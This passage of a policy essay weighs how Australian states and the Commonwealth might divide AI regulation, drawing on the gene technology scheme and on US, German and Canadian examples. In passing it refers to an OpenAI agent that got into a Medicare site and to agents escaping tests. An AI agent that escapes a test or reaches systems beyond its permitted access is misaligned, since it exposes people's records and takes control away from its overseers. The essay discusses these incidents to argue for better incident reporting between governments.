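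A state ban on an AI system would also lack the marketing justification that GM crop bans had. Buyers are very unlikely to pay more for Tasmanian food because the state has banned a chatbot. A state would be more likely to act out of concern for children, jobs or safety. If it cited safety, it would contradict the national regulator, a conflict the gene technology scheme was meant to prevent by allowing state bans only on marketing grounds.

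Tasmania could do much more about the places it runs or licenses. A data centre, like a field, stays in one place, and the state can refuse it planning permission. But if it did, Tasmanians could still use an AI model hosted elsewhere, just as shops can still sell imported GM food under a ban on growing GM canola.

The state could also refuse to buy the model for its departments, hospitals and police. The states have moved at different speeds in reviewing their own use of AI. New South Wales made internal assessments compulsory for public sector AI projects in 2022, with outside review of the riskier ones, and Western Australia introduced risk assessments in March 2024, according to iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework*. In June 2024 ministers from all the governments agreed on a common framework for their own use of AI, which encourages the other states to consider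 similar reviews without requiring them to do so.

Australian states have already tried restricting an AI tool separately, in their schools. In early 2023 Tasmania and several other states blocked ChatGPT on public school networks, while South Australia left it available. Students could still use it at home or on their own mobile connections. By the end of that year education ministers had agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools, and governments had moved from blocking the tools to controlling how schools used them. The bans probably kept ChatGPT out of some lessons, but a state government can't realistically do more than that when the model runs on someone else's servers.

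Workplaces are the other large area of state control, and New South Wales has used its power there to regulate AI. According to BowerGroupAsia's *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards*, the state's Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 requires employers to manage the risks that AI, algorithms and automation pose to workers' safety. A union that suspects a breach can ask for reasonable help to access and inspect the relevant system. The consultancy says business groups fear union power over the introduction of AI.

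New South Wales departed from a uniform law when it acted on AI. Most Australian governments have copied a model work safety Act first agreed on more than a decade ago, and New South Wales has now added rules on AI to its copy. Unless Queensland follows, an employer with offices in Sydney and Brisbane could face an inspection of its rostering software in Sydney but not in Brisbane. Western Australia's gene technology Act also moved away from the Commonwealth's, though not on purpose.

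### What Australian governments have agreed

BowerGroupAsia reported in July 2026 that the Commonwealth would seek the states' approval for its AI standards before taking them to Parliament. National Cabinet, the regular meeting of the Prime Minister, premiers and chief ministers, discussed AI on 26 August and agreed that governments need to manage the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land use. According to the Prime Minister, the Commonwealth will work with the states on consistent, compulsory standards for all three, and its legislation will set minimum requirements that "complement, not duplicate" state planning.

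The standards turn expectations that the Commonwealth published in March into legal duties. The law firm Maddocks says data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut power use when the grid is under strain, build new renewable generation and pay for extra water infrastructure. The standards would apply in every state and territory. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) reports that centres would have to put as much power into the grid as they take out, and that the government aims to simplify approvals that now differ between jurisdictions.

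Under this division, a company that wanted to build a large data centre outside Hobart would still apply to the state for planning approval, while the Commonwealth standards would settle who pays for the new power supply. Because those standards are minimum requirements, Tasmania could presumably set stricter rules, such as a lower limit on water use, as long as they did not conflict with the Commonwealth's. The minimum would stop states from competing for investment by letting a developer pass its costs on to households, but they could still compete in other ways, such as by offering faster approvals or cheaper land.

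The Commonwealth probably did not need the states' consent to set standards for large data centres, because companies build them and the corporations power would support most of the standards. It did need the states' cooperation, because they run the planning systems. PM&C's consultation paper says in a heading that existing approvals "are shared across governments". A Commonwealth law that ignored the state planning offices would have added another approval for developers to obtain, when one of the law's purposes is to speed approvals up.

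The National Cabinet communiqué mentions no agreement on the safety of frontier models and no plan for matching state laws. The leaders could have made such an agreement, since at the same meeting they signed an updated National Firearms Agreement in response to the December 2025 terrorist attack at Bondi Beach. But guns resemble GMOs more than frontier models do. Individuals own guns and keep them at home, mostly beyond the reach of Commonwealth power, so gun control depends on state laws. A frontier developer is a corporation with a global business, and the Commonwealth can regulate it directly.

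Parliament's joint committee on AI did not shift the work towards the states either. Its final report makes more than 40 recommendations, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that they support an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The government has yet to decide which to accept. The committee also wants national standards for data centres, computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

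South Australia is the state most likely to complicate federal arrangements for AI. In August, Premier Peter Malinauskas announced a royal commission into AI, according to SBS News' *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI* (2026). Iain Ross, an economist and former Federal Court judge, chairs it. The other members are Kate Pounder, former head of the Tech Council of Australia, and Christopher Manning, an AI researcher at Stanford University. The inquiry covers the economy, work, schools and public services but not data centres, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026). Its budget is up to $3 million, and the state has promised not to delay any AI rules of its own in the meantime. South Australia has also signed a memorandum on skills, research and investment with OpenAI, whose products the commission will discuss.

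The South Australian Government has asked its royal commission for advice on rules at state level and on those that "need to be managed nationally", according to its announcement, *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*, so the commission could recommend an agreement between governments. But it has until 1 July 2027 to report, and the Commonwealth intends to legislate the data-centre standards early that year, so the commission's national advice may well arrive after the first national law. The opposition leader, Ashton Hurn, objected that a state parliamentary committee had already looked at AI and made 15 recommendations, including that South Australia work with the Commonwealth on "clear, consistent and comprehensive national laws", according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). Hurn has a point about the money, but a recommendation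 to work together doesn't settle which government should regulate what.

### The United States, Germany and Canada

In the United States the states acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, and all must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. New York effectively wrote a mirror law without any agreement requiring it to, though it kept a stricter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

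California's law was already in force when the OpenAI agent got into the Medicare site, but it probably did not cover the incident. The law's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the breach involved none of these. Any report would also have gone to an office in California, so it would have been of little use to officials in Canberra.

President Trump's administration wants one national rule and has tried to stop the states from making their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the order also called for legislation,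 and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline. Under the outline, states would lose the power to regulate AI development, which it treats as inherently interstate. Amodei's federal rules for frontier companies were still only a proposal in November.

The December order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own purchase and use of AI from the legislation it calls for. These are very close to the things Tasmania could still control in the thought experiment, although the American drafters worked under a different constitution and a government hostile to state regulation. The similarity suggests that the division comes from how people use the technology. The Americans have still not settled who should regulate development. California's lawmakers argue in effect that a state rule is better than none, and the case for national uniformity is much weaker when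 the national government has no comparable rule of its own.

Germany's Länder have even less to do with frontier models than Australia's states, because the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the rules on particular uses, such as sorting job applicants. The bill that Germany's cabinet approved in February 2026 gives most of this work to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The authorities that check machinery and medical devices, many of them Länder bodies, continue to do so when the products contain AI. Data protection commissioners in the Länder objected to an earlier draft because it put a federal agency in charge of AI that Länder bodies use.

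This differs from German gene technology law, under which the Länder approve and inspect laboratories. The arrangements differ because a laboratory in Saxony-Anhalt needs a local inspector, whereas one supervisor in Brussels can oversee a model that Europeans use over the internet. Local knowledge still matters for a lift or an X-ray machine that contains AI, and the Länder have kept supervision of those products.

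Canada's federal government tried to pass a national law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which relied on federal power over trade between provinces and with other countries. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Meanwhile, provinces passed laws of their own. Quebec's privacy law has required organisations since 2023 to tell people when a machine alone makes a decision about them, and Ontario passed an Act in 2024 on the use of AI by its public bodies.

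Canada's attempt to set up a cooperative securities regulator shows that a scheme like the gene technology agreement can be lawful and still fail because too few governments join. The Supreme Court of Canada approved the plan in 2018. It closely resembled the National Gene Technology Scheme, with a federal Act, matching provincial Acts and a council of ministers to oversee it. But some of the largest provinces preferred their own regulators, and nothing forced them to join. The new regulator never opened, and in 2021 the governments closed the office that was preparing it.

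### What each arrangement would gain or lose

For each main arrangement in the gene technology scheme, the table compares an AI scheme that copied it with a law that the Commonwealth passed alone.

| Gene technology arrangement | Nearest thing for AI now | Speed | Uniformity | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching state laws | None planned for frontier safety | Much slower | Little gain, since companies are already covered | Gain |
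| Agreement between nine governments | National Cabinet's decision on data centres | Slower to start | Gain only if states would otherwise pass their own safety laws | Gain |
| Six votes to change the law | None | Slower at every update | Small gain | Gain |
| Five votes to appoint the Regulator | None announced | Slight delay | No change | Gain |
| Crop zones for marketing | State control of purchasing, schools and workplaces | No change | Loss in how people use AI, none in model safety | Gain |
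| State advice on licences | None announced | Slight delay | No change | Gain |
| Wind-back notice | None needed | No change | Small loss | Small gain |

Consent improves in every row because each arrangement exists to give states a say, but that benefit has to be weighed against the delay. If each of the nine governments had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal in a given year, the chance that at least six would accept it would be about 99 per cent, and the chance that all nine would accept it only 39 per cent. Governments influence one another, so the real chances would differ, but the gap explains why founding an agreement is harder than running one. Canada's securities regulator failed at the founding stage.

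An intergovernmental agreement can also slow down changes, as the long-delayed gene technology reform shows. Sending every change in a computing threshold to nine ministers for approval would be unwise. For technical updates, an AI scheme could instead copy the food standards rule, under which a change goes ahead unless ministers ask for a review.

The best argument for shared control is that it makes a law harder to weaken. Australia has already reversed course on AI, and a future Commonwealth government could cut the new regulator's powers with one Act of its own Parliament, if the Senate agreed. Under the gene technology rules, any four of the nine governments could refuse to approve such an Act. Developers might also value that stability. But four reluctant states could equally block a tightening of the law after a serious accident. Since the risks are changing quickly and the first version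 of the law will surely contain mistakes, it seems more important for now that the law be easy to amend. A review after five years could reconsider shared control.

States could vote on the regulator's appointment, which would cause very little delay because the vote would happen only every few years. This would make it harder for a Commonwealth government trying to attract developers to appoint someone too friendly to them. However, several states are trying to attract the same developers, which weakens this safeguard.

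The wind-back notice has no purpose if the states have no AI safety laws to wind back to. The crop-zone opt-out has a good equivalent. Each state would decide how its own schools, police and hospitals used AI, while the national regulator decided whether the model was safe enough to sell. This would cause some duplication, since a company selling the same software to eight education departments might have to answer eight sets of questions. The common framework of 2024 was meant to reduce this, but each government can still run its own assessment.

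Information is probably the states' most urgent need. Under the Gene Technology Agreement, state agencies can see all the information in an application. The AI equivalent would be prompt notice of incidents. The Medicare portal belonged to the Commonwealth, but the next agent to escape a test could just as easily get into a state hospital's records, and the developer would report it to a national regulator. That regulator would need a named contact in each state and a deadline for passing the report on. Governments could settle both in a short memorandum before the regulator opens, without votes or matching laws.
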